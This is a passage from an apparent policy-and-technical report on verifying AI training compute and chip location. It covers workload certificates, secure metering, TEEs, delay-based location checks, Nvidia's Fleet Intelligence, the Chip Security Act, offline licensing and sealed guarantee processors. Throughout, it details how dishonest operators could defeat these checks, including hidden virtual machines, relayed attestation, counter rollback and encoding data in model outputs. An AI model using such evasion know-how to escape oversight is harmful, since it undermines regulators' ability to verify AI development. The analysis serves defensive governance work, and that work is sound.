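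Shavit accepted that a well-resourced operator with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's attestation. He relied on inspectors to notice the tampering, reasoning that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways nearly impossible to hide. TEE.fail has since weakened this argument, because its interposer extracted keys from server processors and leaves no trace once removed. Nobody has shown that an attacker can extract the keys inside AI chips without leaving a trace.

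### Workload certificates

Shavit's snapshots sample a run at random moments and leave inspectors to reconstruct the rest. Baker and colleagues want the hardware to account for every job with a workload certificate, a signed record of what the chips computed. It might state, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. They outline how a job would get one:

1. When the operator loads the job, it declares whether the job is training or inference (using a finished model to produce answers). It also declares where the weights and data will be in memory or network traffic.
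2. The system software, meaning the firmware and operating system, compares this declaration with the code and with what happens while the job runs. Secure boot ensures that the machine runs only an approved version of this software.
3. The same software checks that the job obeyed the rule, for example by running a safety evaluation on the model.
4. The hardware signs the result. Alternatively, it signs the logged data, and the regulator tests the data later in a TEE or on a computing cluster that both sides trust.

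Checking the declaration is the hardest part. The operator could encode the trained weights in harmless-looking output, so the software can't assume that whatever leaves the cluster at the end is the trained model. It has to examine activity inside the cluster, where training has recognisable features, such as the way chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights. Doing this reliably when the operator may have disguised its code is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

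Certificates could help a regulator detect an operator that splits one training run into many small ones. Ansari reports a RAND calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22. If each certificate included hashes of the weights at the start and end of the job, the regulator could see which jobs continued from one another and add up the operations across all 58. The operator might change the weights slightly between jobs to break the link, but the next job would then start from partly trained weights of unknown origin, which the regulator could refuse to accept.

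The operator could also build a cluster in which only some chips issue certificates. The other chips could exchange data without logging it, or a dishonest host processor could give a compliant chip instructions that no certificate records. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliant chips require proof that the other chips in the cluster run the approved software. They also suggest that the host processor list every chip in the certificate, but that list is only as trustworthy as the host processor.

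To stop the operator from deleting certificates, each chip could keep a count of them in storage that only the approved software can change. This count would not reveal a job that ran while the approved software was absent, so the paper suggests a hardware counter that advances on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The hardware counter would improve on the hash chains and counters of ordinary logs, which record nothing unless the host makes an entry.

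A limited, open-source version of workload certificates exists, but it is far from the complete system. Baker and colleagues think that, without a major effort, security features built into AI chips will probably have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. They note that leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, lack a region reserved for security functions. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

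### Metering operations and counting connected chips

A regulator enforcing only a compute threshold could ask for less than a full certificate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes signed measurements of a chip's activity. A meter in the chip counts clock cycles or arithmetic operations, and the chip signs the reading with a private key it created itself. The regulator receives the matching public key before the measurements begin.

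O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset the debugging counters in today's AI chips. A secure meter would have to prevent that, and the chip would also have to protect the reading on its way to the component that signs it.

The count must also survive a loss of power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent use. The chip could instead save the count once an hour, with a capacitor supplying enough energy for a final save when the power fails. An operator who disabled the capacitor could erase up to an hour of activity with each power cut. The report also suggests rounding the count up at every restart, which would remove this advantage if the chip added at least an hour's worth of operations.

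A total doesn't show whether the chip was training a model. Software classifiers can often infer this from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that they have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative cloud environments. Nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work, for example by mixing in irrelevant computation.

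The regulator also has to add up readings from the right chips. A host processor can detect its own server's connections, while network cards and switches can detect only the devices directly attached to them. Management software can show the whole cluster, but the operator runs it, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it would resist tampering. They propose that every AI chip have a cryptographic identity and check another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. Encrypting the connections would be another approach, because whoever supplied the keys could control how many chips communicated.

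A training run can look smaller than it is even if the map of these connections is accurate. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips can train one model together if each works on different data and they regularly share averaged updates to the weights. A few compromised devices could carry those updates between clusters that appear unconnected, which would be much easier than tampering with every chip. Ordinary internet links may be fast enough, since Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at such speeds. Shavit's transcripts might expose the arrangement, because a transcript that omitted the updates from other clusters would not reproduce the weights in a snapshot.

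### How close the proposals are to use

Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

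All the main proposals for verifying training are classed as "requires R&D". On-chip metering is in this category because it has no functional prototype, although existing chips contain counters. Schemes like Shavit's still lack an efficient protocol with a proof of security. For TEEs that attest to a training job, Ansari cites attacks that measure a chip's timing or power use and the lack of support for several GPUs at once. Nvidia's newer documentation makes the second reason outdated, but not the first.

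Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would take another 4 years to reach data centres. If work had begun when the taxonomy appeared in April 2026, metering would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

Ansari rates cloud billing records, coarse monitoring of power use and physical inspection as currently deployable. The scale measures technical readiness, so billing records get the same rating as inspection, even though an operator that runs its own cloud produces its own billing records. Ansari does consider the adversary when recommending designs, suggesting that adapted versions of existing counters might be adequate for domestic regulation of cooperative companies, but that a treaty would need a separate monitoring processor in a protected enclosure.

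### Which facts a dishonest host could falsify

The table below lists who produces each fact, who signs it, and who could change or withhold it. A fact is host-dependent if privileged host software could falsify it without anyone opening the machine, and independent if such software could only withhold it. Physical attacks could still falsify independent facts.

| Fact | Who produces it | Who signs it | Who could change or withhold it | Does it depend on the host? |
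|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware identity | A protected component of the AI chip | The AI chip | The host can withhold the report or send one from another chip | Independent, because the host only carries the message and the chip's identity exposes a substitute |
| Operation count | Counters in the AI chip | Nobody at present; the AI chip, if it has a secure meter | The user can reset today's counters | Host-dependent today; independent with a secure meter |
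| Duration | A clock in the server or chip | The processor or AI chip | The host can slow some clocks or pause the job | Partly, because the regulator can time the reports itself but not the work between them |
| Job type | The operator's declaration, which system software checks | The hardware that runs the check | The operator can disguise the job; a dishonest host can skip the check | Host-dependent, because the host loads the code and helps interpret it |
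| Weight snapshot | The AI chip's firmware, at a random moment | The AI chip, unless it stores the hash for inspectors | The operator can mislabel the memory or delete the full copy | Partly, because the chip fixes the hash but the operator's records explain it |
| Completeness | The regulator, by comparing certificates with its list of chips | Nobody | The operator can leave out jobs or chips | Partly, because a counter in a known chip can reveal a missing certificate but an unknown chip reports nothing |

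Job type is the hardest of these to determine without relying on the host. A chip can count multiplications regardless of their purpose, but deciding whether they amount to training requires interpreting the program, which the host supplies.

### Accounting for chip-hours

The usual way to test completeness is to compare the work that the chips could have done with the work that the certificates cover. Take an operator that declares 10,000 chips, all available for a 30-day month of 720 hours:

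10,000 × 720 = 7,200,000 chip-hours

If the certificates cover 6.5 million chip-hours, the operator has to explain the other 0.7 million, almost 10% of the total. Some chips may have been idle or under repair, and electricity meters on each server could support that explanation. With the peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and the 40% utilisation of the earlier training example, the missing hours would be enough for

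700,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^24 operations

This is a tenth of the European Union's threshold, so ten months with the same gap could hide a run that reached it.

The calculation fails if the declared number of chips is wrong. Suppose the operator has 11,000 chips. The true total is then 7.92 million chip-hours, and the 1,000 undeclared chips provide 720,000 of them, slightly more than the gap the regulator is investigating. The operator could submit certificates for all 7.2 million declared hours and appear to have accounted for everything.

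The regulator therefore needs a chip count that doesn't come from the operator. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample to confirm that the operator had not secretly resold those chips. He concedes that the industry had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, some of which governments might never locate. Any training run small enough to fit on these untracked chips could escape the system.

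The certificates should also identify each chip, so that the regulator can reject more than 720 hours from any one chip. An operator who had stolen a chip's signing key could still sign certificates for a month of approved work by that chip while it trained something else.

Another difficulty arises if the certificates record operations and the regulator has to convert them into hours. Baker and colleagues give a formula:

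chip-hours accounted for = certified operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. If the certificates cover 9.36 × 10^24 operations, those operations would take 6.5 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation but only 5.2 million at 50%. An operator that secretly achieves 50% while the regulator assumes 40% therefore has 1.3 million spare chip-hours, which the regulator would wrongly attribute to the certified operations.

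Baker and colleagues propose that the regulator assume a utilisation close to the best achievable in practice. This removes most of the operator's advantage, but it penalises honest operators that are less efficient. If the regulator assumed 50%, an honest operator that reached only 40% would have 2 million unexplained chip-hours instead of 0.7 million. The paper suggests giving such operators technical help to become more efficient.

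### Are TEEs good enough for monitoring?

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) analyses this question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published the paper, which Gloria Z wrote as a fellow there and which does not necessarily represent the institute's view. It explains why TEEs are attractive. Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use confidential virtual machines in AI services to show customers that the company can't read their data. An auditor could use the same kind of attestation to confirm that a service applies safety filters and keeps the required logs, without reading anyone's conversations.

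However, the report covers only one virtual machine. The hypervisor could start a second one without the filters or logs, and neither machine could detect the other. Gloria Z calculates what an operator could do with 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre. At 10^15 operations per second each, 100 GPUs would reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At a more realistic 40% utilisation, they would still need only about 290 days.

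According to the analysis, a launch measurement may also leave out settings that change how the software behaves, and this is perhaps the most likely failure. An operator could then alter the software's behaviour without changing its hash. Relying on the reports also means trusting chip manufacturers with the hardware keys. Countries that don't trust one another are unlikely to accept reports that depend on a manufacturer in only one of them.

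Gloria Z considers today's TEEs too vulnerable to use for verifying a treaty, but believes that years of testing and more open hardware designs could fix most of their security flaws. Gloria Z also finds no settled way to prove that declarations are complete or to remove the need to trust manufacturers.

Shavit and Ansari had already argued that attestation can be useful without being perfect. Shavit assumes the operator will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant, so a real risk of discovery may be enough to deter it. Ansari argues that protection against companies and well-funded private groups only has to make cheating more expensive than complying, while protection against states has to leave evidence that inspectors can find. Ansari adds that even a state could not practically modify thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory.

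This is persuasive for attacks that require laboratory work on every chip, but several of the published attacks need only a modified hypervisor or a single stolen key. Even DDRop's interposers, at $199,000 in parts, would add less than 0.1% to the $300 million that 10,000 chips would cost at $30,000 each.

Attestation probably raises a cheating company's risk of exposure more than it raises its costs. A company needs very few people to misstate a figure on a form, but to forge hardware reports it needs engineers who can exploit a flaw, and perhaps technicians to modify the servers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues make a similar argument for whistleblower programmes, though they caution that loyal staff who each know only part of the plan might keep it secret.

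None of this deters an operator from starting a second virtual machine, which requires no forgery and involves very few people. Stronger TEEs would not change that, because every report the operator sent would be true. A secure meter would help, since it would count the chip's operations no matter which virtual machine requested them, and the regulator could compare the signed total with the certificates. But Ansari found no working prototype of such a meter.

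## Location checks and usage licences on AI chips

A regulator's register of chips is useful only while the chips stay at their recorded locations. US export controls face the same problem, because smugglers can buy advanced AI chips in a country where sales are legal and ship them to China. Two proposed remedies are chips that help prove their location and chips that work only with a current licence. A well-designed location check requires very little trust in the host, because it relies on how fast signals can travel.

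### How signal delay limits distance

The check has three steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and returns the signature.
3. The server notes when the reply arrives, checks the signature and looks up which chip the key belongs to.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the signals can have covered at most 200,000 × t kilometres there and back, so

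distance ≤ 200,000 × t / 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives

200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables don't run straight and the network equipment and the chip take time to respond. These delays loosen the bound on the chip's distance but never make it false.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and an operator says its chips are in Johor, the neighbouring part of Malaysia. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Guangzhou. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, so it could be in either place. Passing the check is therefore strong evidence, but failing it may mean only that the network was slow.

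A cautious regulator would assume a signal speed above 200,000 kilometres per second, because radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to 300,000. At that speed, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away. Guangzhou would still be out of range, since a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

The regulator should also be careful about subtracting the chip's signing time from the measured round-trip time, because each millisecond subtracted lowers the distance bound by 100 km in fibre. If the regulator subtracts 5 milliseconds but the chip can sign in one, the chip could be 400 km beyond the calculated bound. Subtracting nothing is safe, but a chip that takes 50 milliseconds to sign would add 5,000 km to the bound and make the check useless. Such a chip would have to answer the timed challenge with something quicker, such as a MAC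 under a key it shares with the server, and sign a record of the exchange afterwards.

### What a dishonest host can change

The host carries both messages, so it can delay either one and make the chip seem farther away. It can't make the chip seem nearer, because the signature can't exist until the nonce has reached the chip. Controlling the host's clock doesn't help either, since the server times the exchange.

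A computer in Johor can't get around this by forwarding the nonce to a chip in Guangzhou, because the signals would still have to travel to Guangzhou and back. The operator needs something in Johor that can sign, such as a computer holding a key extracted from the chip, or a different genuine chip. Using a different chip works only if the server accepts a signature from any genuine chip, so the server must require a particular chip's signature. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends combining delay-based checks with a central chip registry. It considers these checks much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls.

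Other evidence of location gives the host more room to cheat:

| Evidence | Who produces it | What a dishonest host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Location label | The operator | Enter any place |
| Internet (IP) address | The network | Route its traffic through another country |
| GPS position | A receiver attached to the server | Alter the reading, or supply the receiver with false signals |
| Timed reply from ordinary software | A program on the host | Have a computer in another place reply |
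| Timed reply signed by the chip | The chip, timed by the server | Delay the reply, so that the chip seems farther away |

Even a signed, timed reply shows only where the chip was at that moment. The operator could ship the chip abroad the next day, so the server has to repeat the check and treat a missing reply as a failure. The reply also doesn't show who is using the chip, and a company in China could rent it over the internet. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access, which Nvidia says it is applying worldwide.

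### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is the most widely used tool that might serve this purpose. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. It said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's reporters saw the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

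Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the total. Nvidia is estimated to have shipped nearly 4 million in 2023 alone.

The tool relies on an agent, a program that the customer installs on each server. The agent sends readings such as power use, temperature, memory use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. Most of these readings are ordinary host telemetry, which an operator could falsify. Nvidia's summary of what the agent monitors does not include location. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but this also makes the agent easier to modify.

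Nvidia says the agent can also request the GPU's own signed attestation report, which does rest on hardware. Nvidia's service checks this report daily or on demand. This works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so an H100 can appear in the inventory without attestation. Nvidia's installation instructions say these checks are for systems not in confidential-computing mode. On those systems, no confidential virtual machine protects the agent, and no launch measurement shows whether the operator has changed it.

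How the tool establishes location is less clear. In an early version of NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers assigned their own machines to "compute zones", which could be data centres, states or countries. According to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the agent later took over these assignments. The agent runs on the customer's server, so the label still comes from the host.

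Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* relays a Reuters account of a stronger check, in which the software times messages between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers and locates a GPU about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, also citing Reuters, adds that the optional feature uses the GPU's confidential-computing functions. But Nvidia's release notes up to version 1.9 list no timed challenge that the GPU itself signs.

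This detail determines whether an operator could cheat. Suppose Nvidia times a reply from the agent, and the GPU separately signs its measurements once a day. An operator could run the agent in Johor and keep the GPU in Guangzhou. The computer in Johor would answer the timed message quickly, then forward the attestation request to Guangzhou for the GPU to sign. Nvidia would correctly conclude that a computer was near Singapore and that the GPU was genuine, but would have no evidence that the two were in the same place. Nvidia could prevent this by timing the GPU's own signature.

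Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to download an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature stops a customer from editing the report before giving it to an auditor, but it can't correct false data that the agent has already sent.

Fleet Intelligence may still expose some smuggling. If a dishonest employee had taken GPUs, an honest neocloud could notice because those GPUs would stop reporting. Customers can set the tool to remove machines that stay offline, but they remain in the inventory reports, so an auditor could ask what happened to them. The tool offers much less protection when the neocloud itself is the smuggler.

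### CSET's comparison of methods

In *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged ways to locate chips on their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET preferred timed pings to other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections of chips that owners send in by post. In its documented form, Fleet Intelligence seems closer to inventory software than to timed pings.

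Only physical inspection was also among the methods they found most feasible. An inspector can see a chip regardless of what its host reports, but has to travel to each site. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. Pings cost less than inspections and become more attractive as the number of chips grows, so CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up its leads.

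CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". It says location checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, equivalent to a third of a millisecond of round-trip time in fibre. That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two nearby data centres, so an inspector would still have to find the chip.

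Two of CSET's recommendations address dishonest operators. The first would make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, so that no owner could say the chip had become somebody else's responsibility. The second would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, for example, runs the Fleet Intelligence service itself and would lose sales if its customers' chips turned out to be in the wrong country.

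CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, and have BIS impose one after a testing period if BIS saw the need. The industry could compare methods during that period, but a dishonest operator could choose the weakest one.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make location checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a version the same month, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Cotton's bill covers high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. These chips would need security mechanisms before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

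The bill had not passed by mid-November 2026. Senators were considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual National Defense Authorization Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises a 12 November report by MIT Technology Review. As drafted, the bill would accept inspections, location pings or company attestations. An attestation here is a company's statement and need not involve any hardware. If companies could choose freely among the three, a smuggler would sign a false statement.

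The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been more positive in private. He recalled its representatives' reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this.

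Foster's account comes from one supporter of the bill, but other evidence makes it plausible. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit campaigning for the Act, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already work on the H100. IAPS had also found such checks feasible and relatively cheap without new hardware. Less than three weeks after the interview appeared, Nvidia announced that it would require a location tool for some of its customers.

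The association's objection has some basis, though. The trade groups want proof that the technology works across a global deployment, which the Center for AI Safety calls a catch-22 because nobody can produce that proof without deploying the technology. A trial on part of the fleet would avoid this problem. It should include attempts to cheat, because locating a cooperative owner's chip does not test a prototype against an owner who has put the agent in another country.

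The bill's supporters also disagree with Nvidia about how much smuggling there is. In October, Nvidia called the diversion of controlled products "insignificant" compared with the computing power China already has. CSET says that chips are indisputably reaching unauthorised countries, including China, but that nobody knows the exact volume.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could benefit the chip industry. If the United States could reliably locate chips in a third country, it would have less reason to restrict sales there for fear of smuggling. They caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in the checks before relaxing existing controls.

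### How offline licensing works

A location check can show a regulator that a chip is probably in the wrong place, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described Foster's original plan in 2025, which would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a valid licence before an advanced GPU can connect.

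In offline licensing, the chip checks the licence itself and needs no permanent connection to the regulator. A simple design would work like this:

1. The regulator signs a licence that names one chip and states how long, or how much, it may compute.
2. The operator delivers the licence to the chip by any route.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into it, and checks that the licence names this chip.
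4. The chip runs until the licence is used up, then stops or slows down.

Licensing largely solves the problem of withheld reports, because an operator that refuses to cooperate runs out of licences. A dishonest host can't forge the regulator's signature, and it gains nothing by withholding a licence from its own chip. To keep the chip running without a new licence, the host has to make it accept one that should have run out.

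A chip needs a reliable clock to enforce a licence that ends on 30 June. If the chip gets the date from its host, the host could report 15 June every day. The chip could store the latest date it has received and reject earlier ones, but the host could still advance the date too slowly. A clock inside the chip with its own battery would be better, provided the chip treats a dead battery as the end of the licence.

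The regulator can license a number of operations instead of setting an expiry date, so that changing the chip's clock would not extend the licence. At 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, a chip would use up a licence for 10^21 operations in about 29 days. Licences for 10,000 such chips would permit 10^25 operations in total, so the regulator could also cap the size of a training run by restricting the number of licences it issued. This design needs a secure meter, which today's chips lack.

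The chip must also keep a record of how many operations it has used. If that record is in a memory chip on the circuit board, the operator could copy it when the licence is new, let the chip perform 9 × 10^20 operations, and then restore the copy. The chip would again have its full allowance. Encrypting or signing the record would not prevent this, because the old copy is genuine.

A counter made of fuses inside the chip could prevent the reuse of whole licences. Each licence would carry a number, and the chip would accept the licence only if that number was higher than its counter. It would then burn a fuse to raise the counter. Monthly licences for ten years would need 120 fuses. The chip could keep the remaining allowance in internal memory that loses its contents when the power fails, so the operator would have no old record to restore. But an honest operator would lose the rest of its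 allowance in every power cut, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 new licences before it could resume work.

Alternatively, the chip could create a random number each time it starts and accept only a licence containing that number. This needs no permanent counter, but it fails if the operator can make the same number come up again. AMD's Zen 5 processors have produced faulty random numbers, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the operator can't do this.

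If firmware checks the licences, an operator could look for an old version with a flaw that lets the chip skip the check. Fuses can record the lowest version that the chip will load, which stops an operator from going back after an update but doesn't force the operator to install it. A verifier can reject attestation reports from outdated firmware, but an operator that can bypass the check no longer needs licences from the regulator. Licences with small allowances don't help either, because the chip has stopped checking them. The manufacturer could prevent a return to an older version by building the check into a fixed circuit, but then nobody could repair a flaw in it.

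O'Gara and colleagues' assessment came out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They present offline licensing as an option for less trusted parties, or for a future in which the risks of AI justify it, and do not recommend it for every chip now. They think the power to enforce a rule could make countries more confident that others were complying. They also say the mechanisms need stronger protection against tampering, possibly by states, and treat clocks, counters, secure memory and a secure power source as separate components that need further work.

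A licence has limits even if nobody tampers with the chip. It can cap the amount of computing but not its purpose, so an operator could use the allowance on a prohibited model. Chips already sold without the mechanism would keep working. The party that signs the licences could also shut down another country's data centres by refusing to renew them, a power foreign buyers would be reluctant to accept. Requiring signatures from several countries would make it harder for any one to issue licences secretly, but would give each a veto.

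A regulator could combine the two mechanisms by renewing a licence only after the chip passes a timed location check. A chip smuggled from Johor to Guangzhou would then run until its current allowance ran out, for up to 29 days of training in this example, and could not get another.

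## Designs that do not rely on an honest host

A timed location check can work even if the host is dishonest, because the regulator times the reply with its own clock and the chip signs it. Other checks on AI training could also withstand a dishonest host if something other than the host produced the evidence. The evidence could come from a protected part of the AI chip, a second processor sealed in with it, equipment on the cables, a trusted computer that repeats some of the work, or people. Each option removes the host from the trusted computing base for certain claims but adds something else that the regulator has to trust.

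### Measuring and signing inside the AI chip

The most direct remedy is for the AI chip to measure its own firmware, count its own operations and sign the results. The first code it runs must be permanent, so that no operator can replace it. The chip must also block rollbacks to outdated firmware.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, is already in production. It is a small block inside a larger chip. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, describe how it starts:

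1. Permanent code in read-only memory (ROM) checks the signature on a list of approved firmware, then checks the firmware against the list.
2. A small first stage of replaceable firmware derives a cryptographic identity for the main firmware.
3. The main firmware takes requests from the rest of the chip through more than 100 commands, and has to check whether each sender may use the command.

Caliptra builds the measurements into the keys. If U is a secret unique to the chip and F is a one-way function, the scheme is roughly

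k1 = F(U, H(first stage))

k2 = F(k1, H(main firmware))

The altered BIOS on the Dell laptop only had to send the TPM the measurement of a clean copy. In this design, altered firmware has a different hash, so it receives a different key and can't sign as the approved version. It also can't calculate the right key, provided the earlier stage hides its own secret before handing over control.

With this design, a verifier can check claims about the chip's firmware without trusting the motherboard's firmware, the operating system or the hypervisor. It must instead trust the ROM, the circuits around it and the manufacturer's signing keys. With a secure meter, the same would be true of the operation count. Evidence about the type of job would still depend on the host.

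A root of trust can also have bugs. Caliptra's main firmware once accepted certain commands without checking the sender's privileges or the memory address the sender supplied. An attacker could have used those commands to read or write memory they should not have been able to access.

MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents to look for such flaws. The maintainers of Caliptra and two other open projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, confirmed that 64 of its findings were previously unknown and relevant to security. The number of distinct bugs may be lower, since repeated scans could find the same bug more than once. Some findings concerned missing safeguards that matter only if an attacker has a further ability, such as physical access. In a separate test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, the best run found 17, so a scan that finds no bugs is weak evidence that none remain.

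Open designs let outsiders find these flaws, and the maintainers can fix those in replaceable firmware, but a flaw in the ROM or the circuits stays in every chip already made. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, therefore recommends keeping the root of trust as small and simple as possible.

The record of comparable products is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. They also note that people commonly bypassed secure boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, but that by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had gone several years without an update. Apple, however, controls both the hardware and the software of its phones. A better root of trust in new AI chips would also not secure the millions of chips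 already in data centres.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would add a separate processor to supervise the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) places this "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything else, where it can monitor all data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. A tamper-proof enclosure holds both processors and the AI chip's memory. If its sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs reports. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

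The host still sends the work, but it can't bypass the guarantee processor. The enclosure also covers the wires between the AI chip and its memory, where an operator might otherwise attach an interposer. The regulator now has to trust the guarantee processor, its firmware and the sensors. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties could design and make them. One country could supply the processor and a rival the enclosure. The guarantee processor would also need its own reliable clock and source of random numbers, so that it doesn't rely on the host for either.

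Repairs would become harder, because opening the enclosure to replace a memory module would set off the sensors, and somebody the regulator trusted would then have to install a new key. False alarms would also cost money if they disabled chips. At a rate of one chip in a thousand each year, an operator with 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose ten, worth $300,000. The operator could afford that, but not a fault that set off every sensor in a building.

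A simpler enclosure would be only tamper-evident, showing marks of interference but taking no action. Inspectors would have to examine a sample of enclosures and might discover a violation weeks after it happened.

FlexHEG is still a research programme. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for it in 2024, a small sum by the standards of chip development. They expect the strongest versions to require new hardware next to the AI chip, although weaker ones could fit existing servers. The guarantee processor would also have to recognise a training job when the operator has disguised the code, which is an unsolved problem.

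### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, so it can work with chips that have no special security features. Choosing where to put it is difficult. According to Baker and colleagues, data moves between an AI chip and its memory, or between neighbouring chips, at terabytes per second over connections that outsiders can't easily modify. Between servers, the rate is closer to 100 gigabytes per second and the equipment is easier to replace, but much of the chips' communication doesn't pass between servers.

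Even at 100 gigabytes per second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to record a random sample or analyse the data as it passed. If the operator encrypts the traffic, the regulator also needs the keys. Nobody yet has a complete method for proving from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared program.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping only the links between a data centre and the outside world. Their device is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of undeclared work out of the building. It handles outgoing traffic as follows:

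1. It overwrites the parts of each message that could hide information, such as spare fields in the header, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a signal.
2. It hashes the contents and sends the regulator only the hashes.
3. The operator keeps the original data.
4. The regulator later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it.

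This device doesn't need a processor that both the operator and the regulator trust. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so each side gets a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that only hashes reach the regulator, and the regulator can confirm that the operator hasn't altered them.

The device also needs random numbers that neither side can choose. Each side commits to a number, a for the operator and b for the regulator, before either reveals it. They then combine the two bit by bit:

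r = a XOR b

XOR gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If either side chose its number at random, r is random too.

The main leak is in the AI model's own answers. Small variations in a model's output are normal, so a check has to tolerate some, and an operator can use them to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this hidden capacity at 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produced 2,000 tokens per second could leak

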